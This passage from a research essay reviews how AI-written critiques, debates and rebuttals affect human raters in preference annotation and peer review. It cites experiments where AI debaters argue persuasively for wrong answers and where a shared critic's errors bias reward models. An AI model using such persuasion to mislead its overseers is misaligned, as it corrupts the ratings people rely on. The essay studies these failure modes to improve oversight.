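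Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a similar advantage with stronger AI debaters. Their 21 human judges chose the right answer in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. Both formats had three rounds and the same 900-word limit, so the amount of reading doesn't explain debate's advantage. Letting judges question the debaters didn't change their accuracy, which is useful for annotation because prepared rebuttals are much cheaper than live ones.

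These results conflict less with those of the short debates than they seem to. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with quotations alone, while Michael and Khan compared it with an advocate who argued for a falsehood half the time. Khan and colleagues also tested quotations alone, but only with an AI judge, which was much more accurate without the arguments. Judges in both of the longer experiments did better when the argument they read was opposed than when it was unopposed, but neither experiment tested whether human judges would do better still with the evidence alone. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' experiment did best with evidence alone.

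Hiding the story also means that the judge knows only what the advocates reveal. A lone consultant can leave out the passage that settles the question, but an opponent can quote it. Debate may not have this advantage elsewhere. A rater judging the weather program, for example, already has all the code, so a rebuttal can only direct attention to the right line. A rebuttal adds more when the rater can't realistically check the source, as with a summary of a long report.

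Verified quotations also mattered in Khan and colleagues' experiment. The software marked each quotation that matched the story, and judges were told to trust only those. When the debaters had to argue without quotations, the AI judge was less accurate, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. In a survey, 81% of the human judges who responded said they relied mostly on quotations. A rebuttal about code should likewise point to a line or give an input that the rater can try.

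Debate has had mixed results without hidden texts. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) note in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the 2024 study of weak AI models judging stronger ones found benefits in reading comprehension but couldn't reproduce them on other kinds of task. With human judges and no hidden text, debate did better than consultancy in experiments by Carro and colleagues. Rahman and colleagues found the same for judges with mainstream views.

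### Hearing both sides without replies

In a debate, unlike a consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer and the advocates respond to each other. To separate the effects of these two differences, Arnesen and colleagues tested double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither advocate has seen the other's. They also tested ensembled consultancy, in which the judge scores the two cases separately and a computer combines the scores. The judge was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4-Turbo that couldn't read the story.

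| | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Both cases, separately | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases and the replies | 77% |

Debate had a 9-point advantage over single consultancy. Having both cases accounted for 7 of those points, and the replies for at most about 2. Even those 2 points may come from a difference in training, because Arnesen and colleagues had trained the debaters to beat an opponent and the consultants to persuade a judge unopposed. The debaters' training nearly doubled the amount of text they quoted, while the consultants ended up quoting less, so the debaters may have done better by supplying more evidence. Debates that stopped after the opening speeches, before anyone could reply, were just as accurate as full ones.

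The debaters were small models and the judge was also a model, so the replies may have been poor, or the judge may have made little use of them. Human raters could benefit more from replies by better debaters. To find out, an annotation team could randomly assign raters to read the critique alone, with an independent defence, or with a rebuttal.

For the negative-temperature critique, an independent defence might say that Answer A explains every line and handles days without readings. That is a good reason to prefer A, but it doesn't answer the critique's false claim. If raters return to A as often after this defence as after the rebuttal with the −5 and −9 example, they are probably comparing the two sides' merits without using the rebuttal to judge the claim. The writer of the independent defence must not see the critique, and the defence should be as long as the rebuttal.

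### Replies to peer reviewers

Conference peer review provides far more data than any experiment. Reviewers score a paper, the authors reply, and the reviewers can change their scores. The reply is called a rebuttal, but it is closest to the critique shown to a preference rater, because it is the first argument against the score. Persuading reviewers is also harder than persuading most raters, because the authors must convince them that their own written objections were wrong.

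*Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) reports that 1,193 of 12,154 reviews changed after the replies at a large machine-learning conference, now called NeurIPS. Liu and colleagues give the figure for ACL 2018, a conference on language technology. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, and Lu (2026), in *From peer review nuances to best practices*, cover more recent ones:

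| Conference | Share of reviews with a changed score |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2016 | 9.8% |
| ACL 2018 | 13% |
| ICLR 2024 | 19% |
| ICLR 2025 | 25% |
| EMNLP 2025 | 29.7% |

The rates don't show that reviewers are becoming more open-minded, partly because the scales differ. EMNLP reviewers could change a score by half a point, and about four-fifths of their changes were that small. ICLR reviewers had to choose from 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so a reviewer who became slightly more positive about a paper rated 6 had to raise the score to 8 or leave it unchanged.

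The overall rate also includes reviewers who had no reply to consider. In the ICLR 2025 data, authors took part in the discussion of 73% of reviews. The published counts imply that about 30% of scores rose when authors took part and 4% when they didn't. This gap doesn't measure persuasion, because authors with hopeless scores are probably less likely to reply.

Other reviewers' opinions affect scores too. According to Liu and colleagues, *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (2019) found that authors' replies only marginally influenced final scores at ACL 2018. Those scores depended mostly on the reviewer's first score and how far it was from the other reviewers' scores. At ICLR, disagreement between reviewers fell by 9% to 10% after the replies. Kargaran and colleagues found that many scores changed within an hour of the reviews being released. If the timestamps are right, few authors could have replied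 by then.

Regression to the mean would produce a similar pattern. ICLR 2025 scores that rose had started at an average of 4.64, and those that fell had started at 5.95. The data can't separate persuasion from conformity and ordinary drift without reviewers who score the same paper twice and see neither a reply nor one another's scores. Louis, Vanleke and colleagues (2026) studied 73,000 reviewers' scores from before and after the replies, and they warn of the same difficulty in *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement*.

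Even a perfect measure of persuasion couldn't show whether reviewers changed too little, because nobody knows how many scores should have changed. If a quarter of the replies justified a higher score, the 23% of ICLR 2025 scores that rose would be about the right number, though reviewers may have raised the wrong ones. If 60% did, reviewers raised far too few. Most of the criticisms that Ryu and colleagues checked in ICLR reviews were accurate, so a reviewer will often have good reason to keep the original score. But authors can also fix a real weakness by adding an experiment, which justifies a higher score even though the criticism was sound. Liu and colleagues could judge whether reviewers in their anchoring trial moved far enough only because the trial had a comparison group.

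Reviewers may also change their scores for reasons unrelated to the paper. ICLR (2026) reports that someone leaked the identities of many reviewers and authors midway through the discussion period for its 2026 conference, and that threats and attempts at collusion followed. The organisers reset every score to its value before the replies, so that year's final scores can't be used to study the effect of replies.

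If an annotation tool keeps only the last rating, a rater who changed a rating and then changed it back looks the same as one who never changed it. ICLR's website also overwrites the first score when a reviewer changes it, so Kargaran and colleagues had to save the scores on the day they appeared. Lu points out that, because of this overwriting, a dataset can pair a review written before the authors' reply with a score given after it.

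### Who replies and who has the last word

The stronger the reply, the better the evidence that a rating change which survives it was warranted. If the reply defends a correct rating weakly, gullible raters who abandoned that rating won't return to it, and their changes will look warranted. Good replies are hard to get even from specialists. Judges got 24 debates wrong in Michael and colleagues' experiment, and in 11 of them the debater with the right answer had missed important evidence. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations in 67% of the wrongly judged debates and hadn't answered the opponent adequately in 26%.

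Paying writers for each rater they win back should help. Parrish and colleagues paid a bonus whenever a judge chose the writer's side, and paid more for defending the wrong answer because that was harder. An AI system can write rebuttals more cheaply, but the experimenter should check that it defends bad answers as skilfully as good ones. Michael and colleagues' judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Current models are far more capable, though they may still concede when they know the critique is sound. An honest concession is helpful in an annotation tool, but in an experiment on raters' judgment it reveals the answer, because raters can check whether the defender has conceded.

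If raters also decide when the exchange ends, they can stop as soon as they feel convinced, before anyone can answer the latest argument. Of the 24 wrongly judged debates, 6 ended after one round and 2 ended immediately after the judge changed sides. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in both situations, which seems sensible, although they don't report how often judges who stopped that early were right.

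More rounds don't always help. When Khan and colleagues extended their debates to six rounds with AI judges, the strongest judge became no more accurate, and a weaker one became markedly less accurate after two rounds. For annotation, a reasonable rule is to stop after the rebuttal unless it makes a new factual claim. The misleading rebuttal about the empty loop makes such a claim, so the critic should get one more reply to say that the error comes from the line before the loop.

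Without that extra reply, the defence always has the last word. Second speakers had an advantage in the AI-judged debates described earlier, and if human raters favour whatever they read last, some will return to A after any rebuttal. None of the debate experiments with human judges measured this effect, though Michael and colleagues hid each speech until both debaters had finished the round. An annotation experiment can show the critique and rebuttal side by side for the final rating and swap their positions at random. To measure the effect of having the last word, it can give the critic a closing reply on a random half of the items.

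Each extra text also takes time to read. In the pilot for the two-turn debates, the better judges spent a median of 73 seconds on the arguments and another 56 on the counter-arguments. Tired raters may skip the rebuttal and repeat their second rating, which would inflate the number of changes that seem to survive it. Fatigue isn't inevitable, since the crowdworkers in the single-turn experiment were about 4 points more accurate on their last ten questions than on their first ten. But those tasks were short and paid a bonus for each correct answer. A brief question about the rebuttal would show who had read it, and comparing early items with late ones would show whether raters go back to their first rating less often as the session goes on.

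Researchers should not show the rebuttal only to raters who changed their rating after the critique, even to save time. Raters would soon learn that changing a rating brings more reading, and some would stop doing it. If there isn't time for a rebuttal on every item, the computer should choose at random which items get one, before the rater sees the critique.

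## From the laboratory to working annotation pipelines

A laboratory experiment measures how particular raters respond to particular critiques. A company that buys ratings has different raters, a critic that its engineers keep updating, and contracts that usually reward speed. Some of these differences can be corrected for by recalculating the laboratory results, but others require repeating the measurement in the company's own pipeline.

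### What changes when rating is a job

| What changes | After sound critiques | After unsound critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Raters know the subject better | More changes per critique, but fewer wrong ratings to correct | Fewer changes |
| Raters have less time | Unclear | Probably more changes |
| Raters see the same critic for months | Fewer changes if they tire of it | Fewer if they tire of it, more if they come to trust it |
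| Quality checks reward agreement | More changes if colleagues see the same critique | More changes if colleagues see the same critique |
| Most critiques are sound | More changes | More changes |

These are predictions, and the one about time is the weakest because no published experiment appears to have varied how long raters had with a critique. A hurried rater could save time either by skipping the critique or by accepting it unchecked. Every form of help that Jain and colleagues tested made fact-checking slower, so a rater paid by the item would earn less by using such help carefully.

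Agreement checks are common. Coyne notes that when OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT, agreeing with its researchers less than 75% of the time counted against a candidate. As with peer prediction, such a check pulls raters towards the critique if the reference labels come from people who read it, and away from it otherwise. Paying for accuracy is better in principle but may not be enough. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unassisted raters offered the same bonus.

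The last row of the table rests on the assumption that raters learn how reliable the critic is and adjust their threshold for changing a rating to match. In many experiments, half the critiques are unsound by design, so raters should resist a good critic less in an annotation pipeline than in the laboratory.

### When raters get better

Laboratory results can go out of date quickly, as the third wave of Jain and colleagues' study shows. They reopened their fact-checking task to the same pool of crowdworkers, in four groups averaging 471 people each. Unassisted accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7%. Quoted evidence, the only form of help that had raised overall accuracy in the ten-group wave, no longer made a detectable difference.

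More elaborate help made raters less accurate on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. Unassisted raters were now 74.1% accurate on these sentences, while raters who saw the evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence were 70.0% accurate (p = 0.004). Without the confidence score, the drop was too small to rule out chance. Unassisted raters' lead over the AI on these sentences had grown from 7 points in the second wave to 14, so following the AI could now reduce raters' accuracy more.

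Practice may be only part of the explanation. People could take part in several of the experiments, many had done fact-checking tasks for other teams, and weaker raters may have stopped coming back. The cause matters less to a manager than the fact that help tested on last year's raters can make this year's raters perform worse.

### Field trials

In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial they ran during peer review for ICLR 2025. They assigned each paper to have none, half or all of its reviews selected for AI feedback. The feedback arrived about an hour after the reviewer submitted a review, and only the reviewer and the conference's organisers could see it. Of the 44,831 reviews, 18,946 received feedback.

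| | Feedback | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the text of the review | 26.6% | 9.4% |
| Changed a score before the authors replied | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Changed a score during the discussion with authors | 31.7% | 30.6% |

The first row slightly overstates the effect of the feedback because it leaves out 2,692 selected reviews that the system rated as already well written and posted nothing on. Of all selected reviews, at least 22.4% changed, still an effect of 13 points or more. The effect on scores was about one point at most. Thakkar and colleagues found no significant difference in the average change in scores or in the share of papers accepted.

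This is weak evidence that reviewers resist counter-arguments, because little of the feedback disputed their verdicts. Most of it was requests to make vague comments more specific, and the AI had no access to their scores. It does show that an annotation team shouldn't treat edits to a rater's written reasons as a sign that the rating has changed.

A trial at another machine-learning conference shows how hard it is to keep a control group free of AI. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomly assigned some ICML 2026 reviewers and papers to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 respectively. Neither policy let a model judge the paper, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of critiques. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under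 the ban admitted to using a model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted to a use that policy prohibited.

Suppose that the same share of a critique-free control group consults a chatbot, and that its advice has the same effect as the official critique. The measured effect would then be 77.5% of the true effect, and detecting it would take about 1.7 times as many ratings. The real share could be higher, since people tend to under-report breaking rules.

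The trial closest to a working critic comes from medicine. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. About half of the clinicians had an AI tool that checked their notes and showed a green, yellow or red signal. They had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing but could ignore its advice. Independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, or roughly one treatment error fewer for every 14 visits. (The researchers came mainly from Penda and OpenAI, whose model the tool used.)

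In this trial, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, apparently because clinicians learned to avoid the problems beforehand. A fall in the number of rating changes could likewise mean that raters are catching errors before the critic does. Clinicians could also start to ignore alerts when the developers set the threshold too low, and raters could do the same with a critic that flags every misspelling.

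Korom and colleagues also had AI models grade the visits. GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer treatment errors in visits that used the tool, a larger reduction than the physicians found. The physicians may have missed something, or a model may rate notes more favorably when they follow another model's advice. An annotation team that uses an AI system to produce gold labels faces the same uncertainty, especially if the system is related to the critic.

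### Reweighting a laboratory result

A laboratory hit rate and false-alarm rate say little about the benefit of a critic until someone combines them with the number of critiques of each kind. Only critiques that oppose the rater matter here:

net gain = hit rate × wrong ratings that sound critiques reach − false-alarm rate × right ratings that unsound critiques reach

Suppose 1,000 comparisons have gold labels, and raters respond to critiques at the rates from the ten datasets of AI advice, switching from wrong to right at a rate of 0.34 after a sound critique and from right to wrong at a rate of 0.20 after an unsound one. If raters see sound critiques of 150 wrong ratings and unsound critiques of 50 right ratings, the critiques correct 0.34 × 150 = 51 ratings and spoil 0.20 × 50 = 10, for a net gain of 41. If a less careful critic produces unsound critiques of 400 right ratings, they spoil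 80, for a net loss of 29, even though the raters are just as discerning as before.

At these rates, the critic does harm once unsound critiques reach more than 0.34 / 0.20 = 1.7 times as many ratings as sound ones, which means they make up more than 63% of the critiques. A team doesn't need to know the exact share to tell whether it is above or below 63%. If experts check a random 100 opposing critiques and find 25 unsound, the true share is probably between 18% and 34%, well below the threshold.

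More accurate raters reduce the gain even if they respond to critiques in the same way. Raising accuracy from 75.1% to 82.7% cuts wrong ratings per 1,000 from 249 to 173. If the critic still reaches the same fractions of wrong and right ratings, sound critiques reach 104 wrong ratings and unsound ones reach 55 right ones. The net gain falls from 41 to about 24. It would fall further if the remaining errors were the ones raters find hardest to recognise.

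The weakest assumption is that the two rates carry over to critiques in working annotation pipelines, because they mostly describe responses to verdicts given without reasons. The calculation is best used to find which numbers matter, so that local measurements can replace the borrowed ones.

### Errors that all the raters share

Companies often collect several ratings of each pair and take the majority, which works well when raters make different mistakes. If each of five raters independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only 6% of the time. But if all five read the same false critique, and it raises each rater's chance of being wrong to 60%, the majority is wrong 68% of the time, and adding raters increases that error rate.

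Jain and colleagues' third wave seems to contain an example. They combined AI labels for the confident sentences with human labels for the 280 hard ones and published the accuracy of the mixture. Working backwards from those figures gives the accuracy of the human majority on the hard sentences:

| What raters saw | Single rater | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 74% | 78% |
| Search results and evidence | 76% | 80% |
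| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 70% | 69% |

Voting added about 4 points for unassisted raters and for those who saw only evidence. It added nothing for raters who saw the AI's conclusions, presumably because those raters tended to be wrong about the same sentences.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found a much larger effect with 410 crowdworkers who labelled the themes of quotations from community discussions. Without help, a majority of five workers applied 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When workers saw the suggestions, a majority applied between 81% and 87%. All five workers agreed on 8% of the suggested labels without help and 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance. A manager who monitors agreement between raters would have thought that quality had improved.

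The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against labels from unassisted workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who saw its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers saw Llama's suggestions instead. The two models often disagreed, so the workers had probably moved towards whichever one they saw. Some of that movement may have been warranted, since the labels were subjective and had no gold standard, but Schroeder and colleagues are right to warn against testing a model on labels that it influenced.

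A small shared bias can grow during training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* works through the mathematics for a different source of bias, but the same steps apply to a critic. Suppose raters prefer answers with line-by-line explanations half the time. A shared critic wrongly attacks the explanation in 15% of pairs, and in those pairs a fifth of the raters who preferred the explained answer switch. The preference falls to 50% × (1 − 0.15 × 0.20) = 48.5%. Collecting ten times as many ratings would make the estimate of that 48.5% more precise but would not move it closer to 50%.

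In the Bradley-Terry model, 48.5% corresponds to a difference in reward of ln(0.485 / 0.515) = −0.06. Training on this reward usually includes a penalty of strength λ for departing from the language model's starting point. Ideal training multiplies the odds of an explained answer, relative to an unexplained one, by

e^(difference in reward / λ)

With λ = 0.1, a 1.5-point shift in the ratings multiplies the odds by e^(−0.6) = 0.55, cutting them by almost half. Real training won't reach this ideal, and λ = 0.1 is only an illustration. But a company could easily miss the change, because a reward model that has learned the critic's mistake will agree well with new ratings from people who read the same critic. To detect the change, the test set needs ratings from people who didn't read the critic.

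### Which rating to keep

A team can train a model on the pre-rating, the post-rating or some combination. The critic hasn't influenced the pre-rating, but it still contains errors the critic would have caught. The post-rating includes both the critic's corrections and the errors the critic introduced. Storing both ratings lets the team send only the changed ones to an expert, who decides which version to use.

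For the 1,000 comparisons above, with a perfect expert, the net gains are:

| | Unsound critiques reach 50 right ratings | Unsound critiques reach 400 right ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pre-rating | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the post-rating | +41 | −29 |
| Keep both, check every switch | +51 (61 checks) | +51 (131 checks) |

Even if the expert were wrong about one switch in ten, the gains would still be about 45 and 38. Checking therefore helps most when the critic is bad or nobody knows how good it is. With a reliable critic, 61 expert checks to save ten ratings may not be worth the money.

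*WhoSaidIt (2026)* describes a similar arrangement for labelling facts about speakers based on what they say. Annotators saw a language model's labels only after making their own judgments, and an expert then reviewed a set of cases focused on disagreements. The model caught some details that annotators had missed, such as an Italian speaker's remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

The software has to store the pre-rating when the rater gives it, because the choice-blindness study suggests that asking for it later may not recover it accurately. Each record should also contain the critique, the critic's version and the time of each rating, so that if a critic turns out to have a systematic fault, the team can go back to the pre-ratings for the affected items.

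Training the reward model on both ratings as separate labels is a poor compromise. A rater who switches then contributes one label in favor of each answer, which pulls the two rewards together even if the switch was clearly right, and a rater who doesn't switch counts twice. Discarding raters who often change their ratings is worse, because it removes those who respond to sound critiques along with those who give way to any critique. Ghafouri and colleagues showed how much such filtering can alter majority verdicts.

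### Ratings that move for other reasons

Ratings can change over months of work without any critique. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that prolonged distressing or stressful annotation makes raters favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. Raters who share an employer, schedule and material might shift in the same direction. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same group, 1,000 raters would provide only about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured that correlation among preference raters, and the proposal is still a hypothesis.

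The proposed audit has two parts. Someone with access to the rating records would check whether preferences drift within a session, follow the recent share of distressing requests, or shift for many raters at once when the instructions change. Outsiders would test finished models on 200 requests, a quarter of them about trauma and a quarter about loneliness, and measure how early and how often the answers offer emotional validation. The outside test can detect a suspicious style but can't trace it to the raters, because developers may have wanted a warmer chatbot. The rating records are more useful to an annotation team, which could also include a group that sees no critiques to test whether the critic contributes to any drift.

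Instructions and training can also change ratings. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues had people compare two routes taken by a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost points for moving and gained them for coins and for reaching the destination. People can judge a route by the points it earned or by how far its moves fell short of the best available ones. Showing them either quantity made their choices fit that way of judging significantly better, and so did training them to calculate it.

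Asking people which path had "better immediate outcomes", rather than which they preferred, moved their choices slightly towards counting points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. These comparisons had only nine people per group, and routes on a grid are very different from chatbot answers.

Following a rule more closely did not always improve the result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to count points, and those people followed the rule well, but a reward model fitted to their choices performed worse than one fitted to the control group's. An annotation team that introduces new guidelines and a new critic in the same week won't know which one changed the ratings, or whether the ratings improved.

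### A staged rollout

A team can introduce a critic in stages and stop at any of them:

1. **Run the critic without showing it to raters.** It comments on ratings that people have already given, and experts check a random sample of the critiques that oppose them. This estimates how many wrong and right ratings the critiques would reach, at no risk to the data.
2. **Show critiques on a small, random share of tasks, after the pre-rating.** Hidden among them are gold items, which are pairs with planted flaws and critiques known to be sound or unsound. They supply a local hit rate and false-alarm rate for the calculation above.
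3. **Expand if the estimated net gain is clearly positive.** Some tasks stay free of critiques permanently, and the gold items continue.

*How Humans Help LLMs (2025)* argues that existing quality checks, including hidden tasks with known answers, are hard to apply to preference data. Planted flaws can help test how raters respond to critiques about errors of fact or code, but not critiques about tone. Good results on tasks with known answers therefore don't justify letting the critic comment on everything.

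Estimating a false-alarm rate of about 20% to within 5 points takes roughly 250 ratings after unsound gold critiques. These ratings should cover several dozen items. Raters will begin to recognise gold items and discuss them, so the team has to keep writing new ones. Screening the ordinary critiques by hand will remove some unsound ones but not all, since McAleese and colleagues' contractors left some false claims in the AI critiques they edited.

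Seeing critiques on some tasks can change how raters work on tasks without them, and the layout of the ICLR trial suggests a way to measure this carry-over. The team can randomly assign some raters to see no critiques, some to see them on half their tasks, and the rest to see them on nearly all. Comparing the middle group's tasks with and without critiques measures the immediate effect of a critique. Comparing that group's critique-free tasks with the work of raters who never see critiques measures the carry-over, whether raters have become better at finding bugs or have started waiting for the critic to find them.

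The team should repeat these measurements whenever it changes the critic, the instructions or the mix of tasks, and every few months regardless, because the raters will have changed. It should also decide in advance what result would make it withdraw the critiques, because crowdworkers may well keep liking the help after it stops being useful. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators felt more confident with suggestions, but they worked no faster and did no better on questions that checked their understanding.
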